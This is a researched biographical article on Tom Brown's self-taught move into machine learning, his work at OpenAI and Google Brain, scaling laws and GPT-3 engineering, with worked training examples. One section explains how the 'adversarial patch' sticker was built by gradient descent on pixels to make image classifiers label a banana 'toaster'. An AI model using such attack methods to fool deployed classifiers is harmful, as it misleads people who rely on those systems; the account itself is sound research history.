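# Tom Brown's account of moving from software engineering into machine learning research

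## Who Tom Brown is and why he left startup engineering for AI

Tom Brown is a software engineer and one of the seven co-founders of Anthropic, the San Francisco company that develops the Claude family of artificial intelligence (AI) models. He led the engineering of GPT-3, the large language model that OpenAI published in 2020, and is the first author of the paper that introduced it. Until his late twenties he had worked only at small web startups. He then taught himself machine learning (ML), which means building programs whose behaviour comes from data instead of hand-written rules, and joined OpenAI as one of its first 20 or so employees. He leads the computing infrastructure team at Anthropic, according to a short profile, NeuronFeed's *Tom Brown*. Anthropic went public in November 2026, and CBS News' *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are worth about $20 billion each* estimates that each co-founder's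 holding was worth about $20 billion at the offering price.

### Where the story comes from

Brown has told the story of his career change mainly on three occasions, the first and last about nine years apart. The first was a blog post for South Park Commons, a San Francisco community for people starting over in a new line of work. *How I made the switch to AI research* describes how he joined the community, studied alongside other members and got a position at OpenAI. The post is undated, but Brown (2017) copied most of the text to his own Medium page under the same title on 3 August 2017 and marked it as a cross-post, so the original can be no later than that day.

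Brown's longest account is an August 2025 interview on Lightcone, the podcast of Y Combinator, a firm that funds new startups in batches and coaches their founders. InfoCaptor's *Anthropic Co-founder* is a machine transcript of the interview, with many misspelt names. His most recent account is a public conversation with US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 2 September 2026 in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, which the Indian news agency IANS reported in some detail.

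The occasion shaped each telling. The blog post also advertised South Park Commons and its new speaker series. The Lightcone hosts were friendly, and they belong to the firm that had backed several of the startups in the story. In Chapel Hill, Brown was speaking to ministers at a G20 meeting on innovation, where Lutnick invited him to introduce himself with a little story. Curi (2026), in *Lutnick*, reported that Brown had by then taken a more prominent part in Anthropic's relationship with the White House, after months of conflict between the company and the Trump administration. Brown was mostly speaking from memory, about a decade after the events, to people with little reason to press him on dates, though this is no reason to think that he made anything up.

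### Research engineers and research scientists

Brown's story involves two jobs that outsiders often confuse. A research engineer builds and runs a research team's software and experiments, and often has no doctorate. A research scientist decides which questions to study and which methods to try, and usually has a doctorate and a record of publications. If a scientist proposes a new way to train a model, an engineer may write the program that runs the training on hundreds of computers, and find out why it stopped halfway. A good software engineer therefore already has much of the skill needed to be a research engineer, but less of what a research scientist needs.

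In practice, the boundary between engineer and research scientist is loose. In an interview about moving into ML, the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours discussed how fluid roles in the field are and whether research scientists have more influence on an organisation's vision. Brown's own titles reflect this fluidity. The Org's *Tom Brown*, a profile in an online company directory, lists him as a "Member of Technical Staff" at both OpenAI and Google Brain, Google's AI research group at the time. That title can cover either job. NeuronFeed calls him both a research scientist at OpenAI and the lead engineer on GPT-3 in the same sentence. He joined OpenAI, by his own description, to do engineering work, and began doing research later.

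### The startup years

Brown entered the industry in the summer of 2009, aged 21, as the first employee of a company two of his friends started. The InfoCaptor transcript gives its name as "Linked Language", but this is probably Lingt, a web platform for language teaching that Y Combinator's *Lingt* lists in the summer 2009 batch. He could have gone to a large technology company and thinks he might have learned more software engineering there.

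Brown believes the startup changed his attitude to work. At school, he told Lightcone, people gave him tasks and he did them, like a dog waiting for someone to fill its bowl. The startup would die unless its few members worked out for themselves what to do, and he compares them to wolves who must hunt or see their young starve. He considers this the most valuable change of mindset he has had for attempting larger things. He is judging in hindsight, after his own attempt succeeded, but the later steps of his story are consistent with it, since nobody assigned him to learn ML.

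He went back to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) for a time and then became the first engineer at MoPub, a mobile advertising company. He says he was "really bad at programming" at this point and struggled as a software engineer. His story is poor evidence that a weak programmer can follow the same path. The Org credits him with a master's degree from MIT covering computer science and brain and cognitive sciences, and he was presumably comparing himself with other engineers at ambitious startups. He was also describing a time some years before he turned to AI.

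The college friend Brown considered the smartest persuaded him to start a company, Solid Stage, for Y Combinator's winter 2012 batch. They wanted to make it easier to deploy software and keep it running on servers. Docker, now a standard tool for packaging programs, did not exist yet. Brown recalls that neither the interviewers nor the founders understood very well what the product would be. Y Combinator called the pair back after the first interview, and they found an angry face on the whiteboard beside a question about what they were actually going to build. Brown left about halfway through the batch because he could not see how to give the company a mission he would want to work on for his whole life.

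Paul Graham, a co-founder of Y Combinator, then introduced him to Michael Waxman, the founder of Grouper. (The Org lists Brown as a co-founder and chief technology officer.) Grouper was a dating service that sent two groups of three friends to meet at a bar, and its employees matched the groups by hand. Brown, who says he was an incredibly awkward kid, liked the idea of a safe way for awkward people to meet. He conducted all the engineering interviews. Greg Brockman, who was then at the payments company Stripe and later co-founded OpenAI, was an enthusiastic customer, and he and Brown became close.

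Then Tinder appeared. Its users learn of a match only when both sides have shown interest, and Brown thinks this dealt with the fear of rejection better than Grouper's blind matching did. Grouper's revenue fell, while Brown's main task was still to recruit engineers by pitching a vision he no longer believed in. He left in June 2014, burnt out.

### The reason for the switch

Brown thus made two decisions, to leave Grouper and to go into AI, which the shorter accounts treat as one. IANS reported that a conversation with friends persuaded him to leave engineering for AI. What he told Lightcone suggests that he left Grouper because he was exhausted and the business was failing, and that his thoughts about AI influenced his decision about what to do next.

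Brown said in Chapel Hill that a few friends had suggested to him in 2014 that AI might reach human-level intelligence within their lifetimes, which he took to mean the next 50 years. He found this rather crazy, but reasoned that if it did happen, it would be the most important thing ever to happen to humanity. He compared it to the industrial revolution, which transformed all of society even though it concerned the human body, in his view only the second most important thing about people, after the mind. On Lightcone he used the term "transformative AI", meaning AI that would change society at least as much as the industrial revolution did.

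The argument assumes only that the event has a real chance of happening and that nothing else would matter as much. It doesn't establish whether a particular person can make any difference, and Brown said only that perhaps there was some way he could help.

It is unclear whether Brown held this view at the time or supplied it afterwards. In the South Park Commons post, he writes only that he wanted to help with AI research, and does not mention human-level AI. Two small signs suggest that the concern is an old one. Brown added a link to the August 2017 cross-post for a reading list on AI safety, the work of keeping AI systems from causing serious harm. The Org also records that in 2015 he attended the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit whose reasoning workshops drew many people worried about advanced AI.

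### What held him back

Most of Brown's doubts were about his own ability. He had received a B-minus in linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors and matrices that is fundamental to ML (later in the InfoCaptor transcript he says it may have been a C-plus). He believed that only a "top superstar" could contribute to AI research. His friends thought the plan sounded weird and bad and that worrying about AI safety was as premature as worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and they were not sure he would be any good at the work. These may not be the same friends who had first raised the subject.

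Brown had already had some success with startups, so starting another was an obvious alternative. In the post, he says moving to research felt like throwing away the years he had spent putting in his 10,000 hours, raising money and helping a company grow to thirty people. He went back and forth for about six months, and he says that because of his doubts he did not try very hard.

The worry about superstars had more to do with the facts of the field than the others did, and it was at least partly mistaken because it conflated the two jobs described above. Whatever OpenAI expected of its scientists, it could use someone who knew how to make many computers work together on one task.

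### Reconstructing the dates

Brown told Lightcone that he left Grouper in June 2014 and joined OpenAI, he thinks, a year later. The OpenAI date cannot be right, because its founders announced it only in December 2015. In the InfoCaptor transcript, he says he wrote to Brockman as soon as the announcement came and got an offer of work a couple of months later. That would mean he started in about February 2016 at the earliest.

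The stages he describes support the later date. He spent about three months resting and building an art car, and he wavered for about six months. After his savings ran out, he took a three-month contract with the streaming site Twitch, which paid for six months of study. He does not say that these stages were consecutive, and he could easily have been wavering during the rest and the contract. The table shows both readings.

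| Stage | Length | If each followed the last | If the wavering overlapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rest and art car | 3 months | June to September 2014 | June to September 2014 |
| Wavering | 6 months | September 2014 to March 2015 | June to December 2014 |
| Contract with Twitch | 3 months | March to June 2015 | September to December 2014 |
| Self-study | 6 months | June to December 2015 | December 2014 to June 2015 |

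With the overlap, the whole sequence takes a year, which may explain his "a year later", but it ends six months before OpenAI existed. Without the overlap, it takes 18 months and ends in December 2015, and adding the couple of months before the offer puts the offer in early 2016. The fit is not exact, because the lengths are all round figures and his study seems to have continued after he first wrote to Brockman. The post also mentions three months that he blocked off at South Park Commons to see whether he could make progress. These were probably the first half of the six months of study, though he does not say so.

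Other evidence is consistent with Brown starting at OpenAI in the first half of 2016. In a technical note of 9 June 2017, he wrote that he had spent the previous year in the world of reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error. Shultz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Billionaire Co-Founder Completes Conservative Rebrand*, found that Brown gave his profession as "not employed" when he made a political donation in 2016. Shultz does not give the month, so this is weak evidence on its own, but the answer would be odd if Brown had joined OpenAI in mid-2015 and stayed a year.

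Two smaller discrepancies remain. In Chapel Hill, Brown said that he began studying AI in 2014, but the other two accounts give 2015. He may have started reading soon after the conversation with his friends and studied in earnest only later. In the post, he also wrote that he spent eight years on web startups after graduating from MIT, but the period from the summer of 2009 to June 2014 is only five years, including his return to university. He may have counted up to the time of writing, since the cross-post appeared in 2017, eight years after 2009.

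For anyone weighing a similar move, the length of the gap between Brown's jobs matters most. According to the post, six months of focused work led to a position at OpenAI, so a reader could assume that six months of savings is enough. Brown went about 20 months or more between leaving Grouper and starting at OpenAI, and he ran out of money along the way. The eight years matter a little, because they make him sound like a more seasoned engineer than he was. The year he first opened a textbook and his exact grade in linear algebra hardly matter.

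## How he taught himself machine learning

In the InfoCaptor transcript, Brown says the Twitch contract gave him six months of runway, meaning time he could live without a salary. This let him study full-time. He does not say what hours he kept, but 40 hours a week for six months comes to about 1,000 hours. Someone studying ten hours a week in the evenings would need about two years to do the same.

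The contract must have paid well. Brown had to cover nine months of living costs, three during the contract and six after it, so unless he had other income, his monthly pay was at least three times his monthly spending. By comparison, someone who saves a fifth of their pay needs two years to save six months of living costs.

Brown settled on six months because he thought he needed that long to have a chance of getting a job, and to help a research team instead of slowing it down. He was guessing, since he had not yet studied the subject. He had three possible employers in mind. DeepMind was a London company, owned by Google since 2014, whose programs had learned to play Atari video games from the screen image. Google Brain worked on deep learning, the branch of ML that uses neural networks with many layers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) was a small nonprofit in Berkeley,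 California, that worked on the mathematical theory of keeping very capable AI under control. Brown's plan would have prepared him better for the first two than for MIRI, where the work was largely proofs.

### The study plan

The plan, as Brown recalled it to Lightcone, included a machine learning course on Coursera, some Kaggle projects, the textbook *Linear Algebra Done Right* and a book on statistics. He said it is probably the wrong plan for people now. His blog post adds two resources he found useful in getting started, a Stanford course and a Quora answer by Greg Brockman.

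Coursera is a website that offers university courses online. Brown does not name the one he took, but the most likely candidate is *Machine Learning* by Andrew Ng of Stanford, by far the best known at the time. It covered how to fit a line to data, how to sort examples into classes, how a small neural network works, and how to check that a program also does well on new data. Ng had co-founded both Coursera and Google Brain, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Andrew Ng*, so Brown may have been learning from a founder of one of the teams he hoped to join. In *How to Build a Career in AI, Part 2*, Ng later argued for starting with a course because separate web pages repeat each other, use inconsistent terms and leave gaps.

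He practiced on Kaggle, a site where companies and researchers publish a dataset with a prediction task, and anyone can enter a program and see how it ranks. Warden (2016), in *how to break into machine learning*, recommended it to engineers whose jobs offered no ML work. His method was to follow a few of the solutions that past contestants had described on the forums, then pick a similar new contest and try different options to improve the result. But a contestant can get good scores this way without understanding why. *How I got into deep learning*, by another self-taught engineer, describes quick progress on Kaggle that left gaps in the fundamentals.

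The two textbooks covered fundamentals. Sheldon Axler's *Linear Algebra Done Right* is a proof-based book for a second course in the subject. It explains what matrices do to vectors and why, with little calculation by hand. An engineer who only wanted to run ML programs could do without it. Brown may also have wanted to make up for the weak grade that had worried him. Statistics is more useful in everyday ML work. If one program labels 900 of 1,000 test pictures correctly and another labels 910, chance could easily account for the difference, and someone who doesn't know this can waste weeks on improvements that are not real.

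The Stanford course, CS231n, was the most advanced part of the plan. Karpathy, who designed it and was its main teacher, describes it as Stanford's first class on deep learning. It had 150 students in 2015 and 750 in 2017. According to Stanford, students write and train their own neural networks during the ten-week course. The winter 2016 syllabus, which Narayanan (2017) archived, moves quickly from simple classifiers in the second lecture to improving them step by step in the third and backpropagation in the fourth. Backpropagation is the method for working out how much each part of a large network contributed to an error.

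To train networks of this kind, Brown needed a GPU, a chip that does many simple calculations at once. He says he "bought" one with credits he had as a Y Combinator alumnus and connected to it from his own computer. He was probably renting time on a machine in a data centre, since startup credits usually pay for that. This small privilege removed one cost from his tight budget.

Brockman's Quora answer is about how an engineer can best pick up deep learning. In 2018, OpenAI Gym's *Learning resources*, a page for users of OpenAI's toolkit for testing learning programs, listed it first among its recommendations. Brockman was an odd authority on the subject at that point, because he had not yet managed to move from software engineering into machine learning himself.

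The AI safety reading list that Brown added on Medium is *AI safety syllabus*, by the researcher Jan Leike (2016). It dates from August 2016, too late for Brown's plan. Leike asked for much more than Brown's plan did: several textbooks, game theory, some philosophy, and usually a doctorate for anyone who wanted a research job. He also considered reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) the most promising approach to general intelligence. Brown's original list contains nothing on reinforcement learning, although DeepMind was famous for it and Brown would spend much of his first period at OpenAI on it.

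### Why the courses taught with pictures

Brown mostly practised image classification, which means getting a program to label a picture correctly, for example as "cat". He told Lightcone that all the courses taught it. *Lecture 1* of that winter's CS231n (Li, Karpathy and Johnson, 2016) presented image classification as one of the most important problems in visual recognition and as the focus of the course.

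The emphasis came from the recent success of AlexNet, a neural network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest by a wide margin. Programs in this yearly contest label photographs, and their error rate is how often the right label is missing from their five best guesses. *Cat Detection from Scratch* puts the error rate at about 26% in 2011 and under 5% by 2015. The Lex Fridman Podcast's *Ilya Sutskever* treats AlexNet's win as the start of the deep learning revolution. Sutskever was one of AlexNet's three authors and later co-founded OpenAI.

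Working with images also suited beginners because large labelled collections were free, a single number measured how well a program was doing, and one GPU could train a respectable network. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, did not appear until 2017. What Brown learned still carried over, because a language model also picks a label when it chooses the next word from a fixed list.

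### One training step

A small example shows how much mathematics the courses required. Suppose a program must decide whether a picture with only two pixels, whose values are 1 and 2, shows a cat. It does, so the correct label is 1 rather than 0, the label for a picture without a cat. The program has one adjustable number, or weight, for each pixel, and the weights start at 0.5 and −0.25.

The program multiplies each pixel by its weight and adds the results to get a score:

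score = (0.5 × 1) + (−0.25 × 2) = 0

It then turns the score into a probability with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−score)), where e is about 2.718. A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, so the program treats both outcomes as equally likely.

Training should move the weights so that the probability rises towards 1. The size of the program's mistake is its loss, here the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct label. The gradient is a list of how fast the loss changes as each weight changes. Boykis (2024) explains the method, gradient descent, as calculating the gradient and then changing the weights in the direction that reduces the loss. For this kind of loss, the calculus boils down to one short rule for each weight:

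gradient = (probability − correct label) × pixel

The two gradients are (0.5 − 1) × 1 = −0.5 and (0.5 − 1) × 2 = −1. The program multiplies each gradient by a small number, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from its weight. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first weight becomes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 and the second becomes −0.25 + 0.1 = −0.15.

| | Before the step | After the step |
|---|---|---|
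| Weights | 0.5 and −0.25 | 0.55 and −0.15 |
| Score | 0 | 0.25 |
| Probability of "cat" | 0.5 | about 0.56 |
| Loss | about 0.69 | about 0.58 |

The second weight moved twice as far as the first because its pixel was twice as bright and so had twice the influence on the score. Real training repeats this step many thousands of times with different pictures.

Most of this is school arithmetic. Linear algebra comes in when there are many numbers. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 values, and a program that chooses among ten labels needs a weight for every pairing of value and label, or 30,720 weights. Matrices express that calculation compactly, and GPUs do it well. Calculus comes in when the network has several layers and the gradient must pass back through each of them. Software now does this automatically, which is why Ng thinks engineers need less calculus than they once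 did. CS231n still starts from the same point. In *Stanford CS231N*, tuananhbui89 summarises a 2025 lecture that begins with a two-by-two-pixel picture and a score of this kind. A B-minus in linear algebra was enough to follow the course.

### South Park Commons and the reading group

Brown studied with others at South Park Commons. In *A note from our founder*, Sanghvi writes that it began with ten people reading new AI papers around her dining table. Several had been early engineers at Facebook, Dropbox and Stripe. The organisation gives 2016 as its starting year, which seems to conflict with Brown studying there in 2015. Both dates may be right, because according to an encyclopedia draft, *South Park Commons*, informal gatherings at Sanghvi's home began after she left Dropbox in 2015 and the workspace followed in 2016.

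Brown set himself a three-month trial there, which took less courage than starting a new career. It probably also left him some money to look for other work if the trial went badly. Several other members were interested in ML, so they went through a curriculum of courses together and set up a group to read research papers. Researchers learn of new results through papers rather than courses, which teach settled material. A beginner reading a paper alone can easily get stuck on a term that someone else in a group knows.

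South Park Commons gives a different account on its website, saying that Brown came to explore ideas for a new consumer startup and the ML group drew him in. This is not a careful record, since it says he joined Google Brain before OpenAI and leaves out his first year at OpenAI. South Park Commons also invests in its members' startups, which gives it a reason to credit the group. But Brown admits that he wavered and thought about founding another company, so he may well have arrived considering both a startup and machine learning.

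After OpenAI's announcement, Brockman introduced Brown to someone the InfoCaptor transcript calls "Peter Aiel", almost certainly Pieter Abbeel, a Berkeley professor who specialised in robotics and reinforcement learning. Abbeel helped Brown put together a small course for himself, and Brown reported his progress about once a month. This may have filled the gap in his original plan.

Brown credits the community mainly with calming his nerves. He could be a novice there and put aside what he calls his "armor of expertise", and he says things became vastly easier once he got over his fear.

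### Brockman's nine months

Brockman ran into the same difficulty, though he was a co-founder of OpenAI and worked among some of the best researchers in the field. In *How I became a machine learning practitioner* (July 2019), he writes that he made little progress towards ML expertise in the organisation's first three years. His software skills were always in demand, so he kept putting off learning ML.

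In July 2017, Brockman made his first attempt at machine learning. OpenAI was building a program to play the video game Dota 2, and he tried to train a neural network to copy recorded human play, but small bugs corrupted his results. A colleague started from his code, then found a way to get better results without it. Brockman never tried machine learning on that project again. Brown recommended Brockman's Quora answer in August 2017.

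In November 2018 Brockman set aside three months to build a chatbot. He worked through the language parts of OpenAI's own training curriculum and wrote two language models, one of an older design and one transformer. He then adapted GPT-1, an early OpenAI language model, to conversation. It produced long messages so slowly that he made himself attempt a change that affected every part of the model, something he had been too timid to try with someone else's model before. He threw away several attempts, but when the change worked a few days later, he understood how the whole model fitted together. He felt able to benefit from the experts around him only after these three months, and Sutskever and another colleague agreed to advise him on a real project.

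Brockman says his biggest obstacle was "getting ok with being a beginner again". His case suggests that expert colleagues are not enough, since he had had them for three years, but it doesn't show that they are unnecessary. He kept his job throughout, whereas Brown was living on the Twitch money. Brockman told his readers that they could probably do it too, in a post that ends by inviting great engineers to apply to OpenAI. In a later post, *It’s time to become an ML engineer*, he was more cautious and put the success rate of the engineers he had seen enter the field at about 50-50.

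Brown responded on Twitter the day the 2019 post came out. He wrote that learning ML engineering is a long slog even for a programmer of Brockman's ability, because an engineer waits minutes or days to see the effect of a change, compared with seconds in ordinary programming, and because errors are often silent. The cat example can illustrate silent errors. If the programmer adds the gradient by mistake instead of subtracting it, the weights become 0.45 and −0.35 and the probability falls to about 0.44, but the program runs without any error message. Anyone checking would notice this with two weights, but in a large network a subtler mistake may only make the results somewhat worse.

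Brown advised first checking that the model can memorise a single small batch of examples, because a model that cannot is broken. He then recommended an approach he called the "ratchet". The engineer starts with a working model, trains it on a small task that takes about a minute, and records how the loss falls. After each tiny change to the code, the engineer repeats the task and compares the loss curves, and runs the full training only after about five changes.

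Brown learned some of this long after his six months of study. In his June 2017 technical note, he described returning to image classification and trying to make his program give exactly the same result on every run. On an ordinary processor, a simple sum came out as 23.066511 all four times. On a GPU, the last digits varied, because the chip adds numbers in whatever order they become ready and rounds as it goes. Brown gave up on exact repetition and decided to run each experiment several times and overlay the curves.

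## From an engineering job at OpenAI to research on GPT-3

### How OpenAI hired him

Brown said on Lightcone that he wrote to Brockman, whom he knew from Grouper, after OpenAI's announcement in December 2015. He told Brockman that he had gotten a B-minus in linear algebra but knew some engineering and had done a bit of work on distributed systems, software that makes many computers work together on one job. He wanted to help in any way he could and was "happy to mop floors". Brockman replied that few people knew both ML and distributed systems, and that Brown should go ahead.

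Brown had more to offer than this message suggests. OpenAI's *Team update*, which introduced him to the public, credits him with early versions of the core server at MoPub, by then the world's largest mobile ad server. An ad server has to answer huge numbers of requests without delay, which takes many machines. Staff biographies tend to flatter, but judging by this one, Brockman was probably interested in Brown's skills as well as in helping a friend.

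Pieter Abbeel, who was helping Brown with his studies, had advised OpenAI since before it existed and later took leave from Berkeley to work there full-time, according to OpenAI's *Welcome Pieter and Shivon*. Brown therefore had two contacts who could vouch for him. After a couple of months of regular check-ins, one of them (the InfoCaptor transcript only has "he") told him that OpenAI needed help with the video game StarCraft. Brown doesn't mention an interview or test.

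In Chapel Hill, Brown said he was one of the first 20 employees. OpenAI's notices suggest he was hired slightly after the first 20. *Team update August*, probably from 2016, does not include him. A later notice gives the team's size as 45 and lists him among 15 newcomers, alongside seven former interns who had become full-time staff. If nobody had left, 23 people were there before these 22. But OpenAI may have announced him long after he started, so his figure could still be right.

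### The StarCraft job

OpenAI wanted Brown to help build an environment for StarCraft, a strategy game in which players raise armies and fight in real time. An environment is the software that connects a game to a learning program. It gives the program the picture and the score, and sends the program's moves back to the game. Clark (2016) wrote in *Import AI Issue 19* that reinforcement learning researchers now needed large numbers of rich environments. He thought this was why Facebook had released a StarCraft tool and DeepMind had teamed up with the game's maker.

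It is unclear what became of Brown's StarCraft work. In December 2016, OpenAI released Universe, a collection of about a thousand environments. XinReality's *OpenAI Universe* names StarCraft as one of them, but OpenAI's announcement, *Universe* (2016), does not. The announcement's credits list Brown under demonstrations, environment integrations and the website, but not under the results of the learning programs. This fits his statement that he did no ML work during his first nine months at OpenAI.

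The work was still demanding, because OpenAI wanted one program to handle 20 games at 60 pictures a second, or 1,200 pictures a second in total. At three bytes per pixel, a picture of 1,024 by 768 pixels takes up about 2.4 megabytes, so the program would have to handle nearly 3 gigabytes every second. The engineers wrote software that updated each picture incrementally instead of reading it all again. The demonstrations were recordings of people playing, which OpenAI used to train programs to copy humans before the programs began learning by trial and error. Brown supplied researchers with what they needed and could see how they used it.

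### Learning from human preferences

Brown's first research paper, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), came out in June 2017. In reinforcement learning, a program learns to maximise its reward, a number that a programmer normally defines with a formula. The researchers looked for a way to train programs on tasks for which nobody can easily write the formula, such as doing a backflip. They had safety in mind, because a formula that gets a complex goal slightly wrong can lead to undesirable or even dangerous behaviour (OpenAI, *Learning from human preferences*, 2017).

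A person watches two clips of the program's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A neural network, the reward predictor, learns to give higher rewards to the kind of behaviour people pick. It turns its predicted rewards for clips A and B into a probability:

probability that the person prefers A = e^(reward of A) / (e^(reward of A) + e^(reward of B))

If the predicted rewards are 2 and 1, the probability is about 0.73. This uses the formula from the cat example, with the difference between the two rewards as the score, and training again reduces the loss. Meanwhile, the program learns by trial and error to maximise the predicted reward. People keep comparing its latest attempts, which stops it from exploiting mistakes in the predictor.

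With 700 human comparisons per task, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on simulated robots. The results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were mixed. The method did better than ordinary reinforcement learning at the racing game Enduro, where people rewarded any progress towards passing other cars, but it never got past the first level of Qbert. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time.

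Brown is the third of six authors, and much of his part was probably software. OpenAI's *Gathering human feedback* announced a public version of the system called RL-Teacher, with a reward predictor, an example program to train and a web page for comparing clips. The system took less than 1,000 lines of code, not counting the programs to be trained. SourcePulse's *rl-teacher* lists the code under Brown's username. Brown and seven co-authors also applied the method to language models in a 2019 paper, which Ecosyste.ms' *lm-human-preferences* cites. Companies later made this approach a standard part of training chatbots.

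### The toaster sticker

Brown says he spent a year at OpenAI and a year at Google Brain before returning to OpenAI. The papers support this. In June 2017, DeepMind (2017) still described him as one of the OpenAI researchers on the preferences project. In the version for that December's conference, Christiano and colleagues listed his employer as Google Brain and noted that he did the work at OpenAI. At Google, according to The Org, he worked with Ian Goodfellow's group on attacking and defending ML systems.

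The best-known result was a sticker that fools image classifiers. Researchers already knew how to fool a classifier by slightly changing every pixel of a picture, but the attacker usually had to tailor the changes to one picture. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) designed a single patch that works on almost any picture. They photographed a banana on a table, and the classifier labelled it "banana" with 97% confidence. After they put the printed sticker beside the banana, the label changed to "toaster", with 99% confidence.

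Brown and his colleagues made the patch by gradient descent, but adjusted the pixels instead of the weights. In the cat example, the first weight is positive and the second negative, so brightening the first pixel and darkening the second makes "cat" more likely. They adjusted the patch's pixels in the same way to make "toaster" more likely, while pasting the patch into many pictures at random positions, sizes and angles so that it could not depend on any one background. They think it works because a classifier has to choose a single label and picks whatever stands out most. A photograph of a real toaster fooled the classifiers much less often than the patch did.

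The demonstration somewhat favoured the attack, because the classifier it fooled was one of the five used to design the sticker. On an outside company's phone app, the patch worked only when it filled much of the picture. A survey of later work, *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (2022), credits Brown and his colleagues with the first patch attack produced by training.

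This paper is the clearest evidence that Brown became a researcher as well as an engineer. He is its first author, with Dandelion Mané as an equal contributor, and it is about an idea more than a piece of infrastructure. It appeared two years after his first message to Brockman.

### Why he turned to scaling

Brown returned to OpenAI around 2018. Some of his colleagues, several of them physicists, were measuring how language models improve with size. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models ranging from 768 parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to 1.5 billion. They compared the models by their loss, the measure from the cat example, here averaged over predictions of the next token (a word or piece of a word).

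They found that loss follows a power law in computing power, provided that a developer splits the computing power well between a larger model and more data:

loss = (constant / computing power)^0.05

Each tenfold increase in computing power multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, so the loss falls by about 11%. On a graph where each step along either axis multiplies the value by a fixed factor, the results form a straight line. The table applies the law to a model with an invented starting loss of 3. The last column is e^(−loss), roughly the probability that the model typically gives to the correct next token.

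| Computing power | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 5% |
| 10 times | 2.67 | 7% |
| 100 times | 2.38 | 9% |
| 1,000 times | 2.12 | 12% |
| 1 million times | 1.50 | 22% |

Halving the loss therefore takes about a million times as much computing power. Brown remembers researchers complaining that scaling was inelegant brute force, but the trend's reliability impressed him. He told Lightcone that a very straight line over 12 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) convinced him to move all of his work into scaling.

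His figure of twelve orders of magnitude is too high. Kaplan and colleagues give eight for computing power, six for model size and a little over two for data. GPT-3 later extended the computing power trend by another two, to ten. Eight is still a remarkable range for a fitted line, and his reason for changing direction does not depend on the higher figure.

Brown also had practical reasons to expect fast progress. OpenAI was not yet spending much on training, so it could easily spend more. His colleague Danny Hernandez had measured how quickly better algorithms were reducing the computing power needed for a given result, and the two trends reinforced each other. According to IANS, Brown said in Chapel Hill that the scaling research had shortened his group's estimate for human-level AI from 50 years to under about 10.

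The scaling laws alone cannot support such a date. They predict loss from resources, but not which loss corresponds to human-level ability or how soon anyone will pay for the computers. Kaplan and colleagues also pointed out that the curve must flatten before the loss reaches zero. Brown had to add his own judgement about spending, algorithms and what a lower loss would mean in practice.

He contributed engineering to the paper. Kaplan and McCandlish led the research, and Brown and three others wrote the optimised version of the transformer that the team tested. The comparison needed many training runs, and efficient code made each one cheaper.

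### Testing the trend with GPT-3

According to the scaling laws, a developer with ten times the computing power should make the model about 5.4 times larger and use only about 1.9 times as much data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) connects this advice to the development of very large models such as GPT-3. In 2022, however, DeepMind researchers found that developers should increase data about as fast as model size.

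In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) trained eight models, ranging from 125 million parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion. The previous model, GPT-2, had 1.5 billion. The loss continued to follow the power law with only a slight departure. To check whether a lower loss also made the models more useful, they gave GPT-3 a few examples of a task in ordinary text, without further training, and asked it to continue.

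In one test, GPT-3 had to supply the last word of a passage. Other researchers had seen small gains from larger models on this test and argued that more hardware and data were not the way to make progress. GPT-3 got 86.4% right, against a previous best of 68%. It still did badly on some tests, including judging whether one sentence follows from another.

Brown is the first of 31 authors, though four of them, including him, contributed equally. According to the list of contributions, he worked on the large models, the training infrastructure, the methods for splitting a model across chips, and the experiments that preceded the main training run.

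### Why GPT-3 needed a distributed-systems engineer

GPT-3 was too large to fit on one chip. At two bytes each, its 175 billion parameters take up 350 gigabytes of memory. OpenAI trained it on Nvidia V100 GPUs, the larger version of which holds 32 gigabytes, so storing the model alone takes 11 chips. Training takes several times more memory, because it also requires storing the gradients and a running record of past changes to each parameter.

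Brown and his colleagues divided the model in two ways. They put different layers on different GPUs, so that, for example, twelve groups of GPUs could each hold eight of the 96 layers. They also split the large matrix multiplications inside a layer, with each GPU computing part of the answer. The GPUs then had to exchange results constantly. Dividing the work badly leaves expensive chips idle, waiting for data.

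Time was the other constraint. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that training takes about six operations per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the gradients. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens:

6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.15 × 10^23 operations

One GPU doing 30 trillion operations a second, a plausible working speed for a V100, would need about 10.5 billion seconds, or 333 years, to train GPT-3. If the GPUs never had to wait for each other, a thousand would need four months and ten thousand would need 12 days. In practice, chips fail, connections slow down, and one faulty machine can hold up all the others. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) quotes an anonymous participant in a workshop on GPT-3 who compared such projects to particle accelerator experiments.

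Brown wrote in June 2020 that GPT-3 had involved "a bunch of gnarly distributed system problems", which he loved but called an acquired taste. The team had tried to remove test questions from the training text, but a bug left some in. Retraining the model would have cost too much, so they measured how far the leftover questions distorted the scores and found little effect on most tests.

### Making experiments faster

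Between GPT-2 and GPT-3, OpenAI moved from TPUs, Google's chips for machine learning, to GPUs. A Lightcone host described Brown as the one engineer who made this change. Brown did not respond to that description, but he said the move was partly because PyTorch on GPUs was better software than TensorFlow on TPUs. PyTorch and TensorFlow are toolkits for writing neural networks, and better software let the researchers try ideas more quickly.

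He had made the same case in July 2019, in the Twitter posts that also recommended memorising a single batch and the "ratchet". At the time, TensorFlow normally required the programmer to define the whole calculation before running any of it. PyTorch ran each line in turn, so an experiment started sooner and the programmer could stop it halfway to look at the numbers. Brown acknowledged that a new version of TensorFlow might solve some of these problems.

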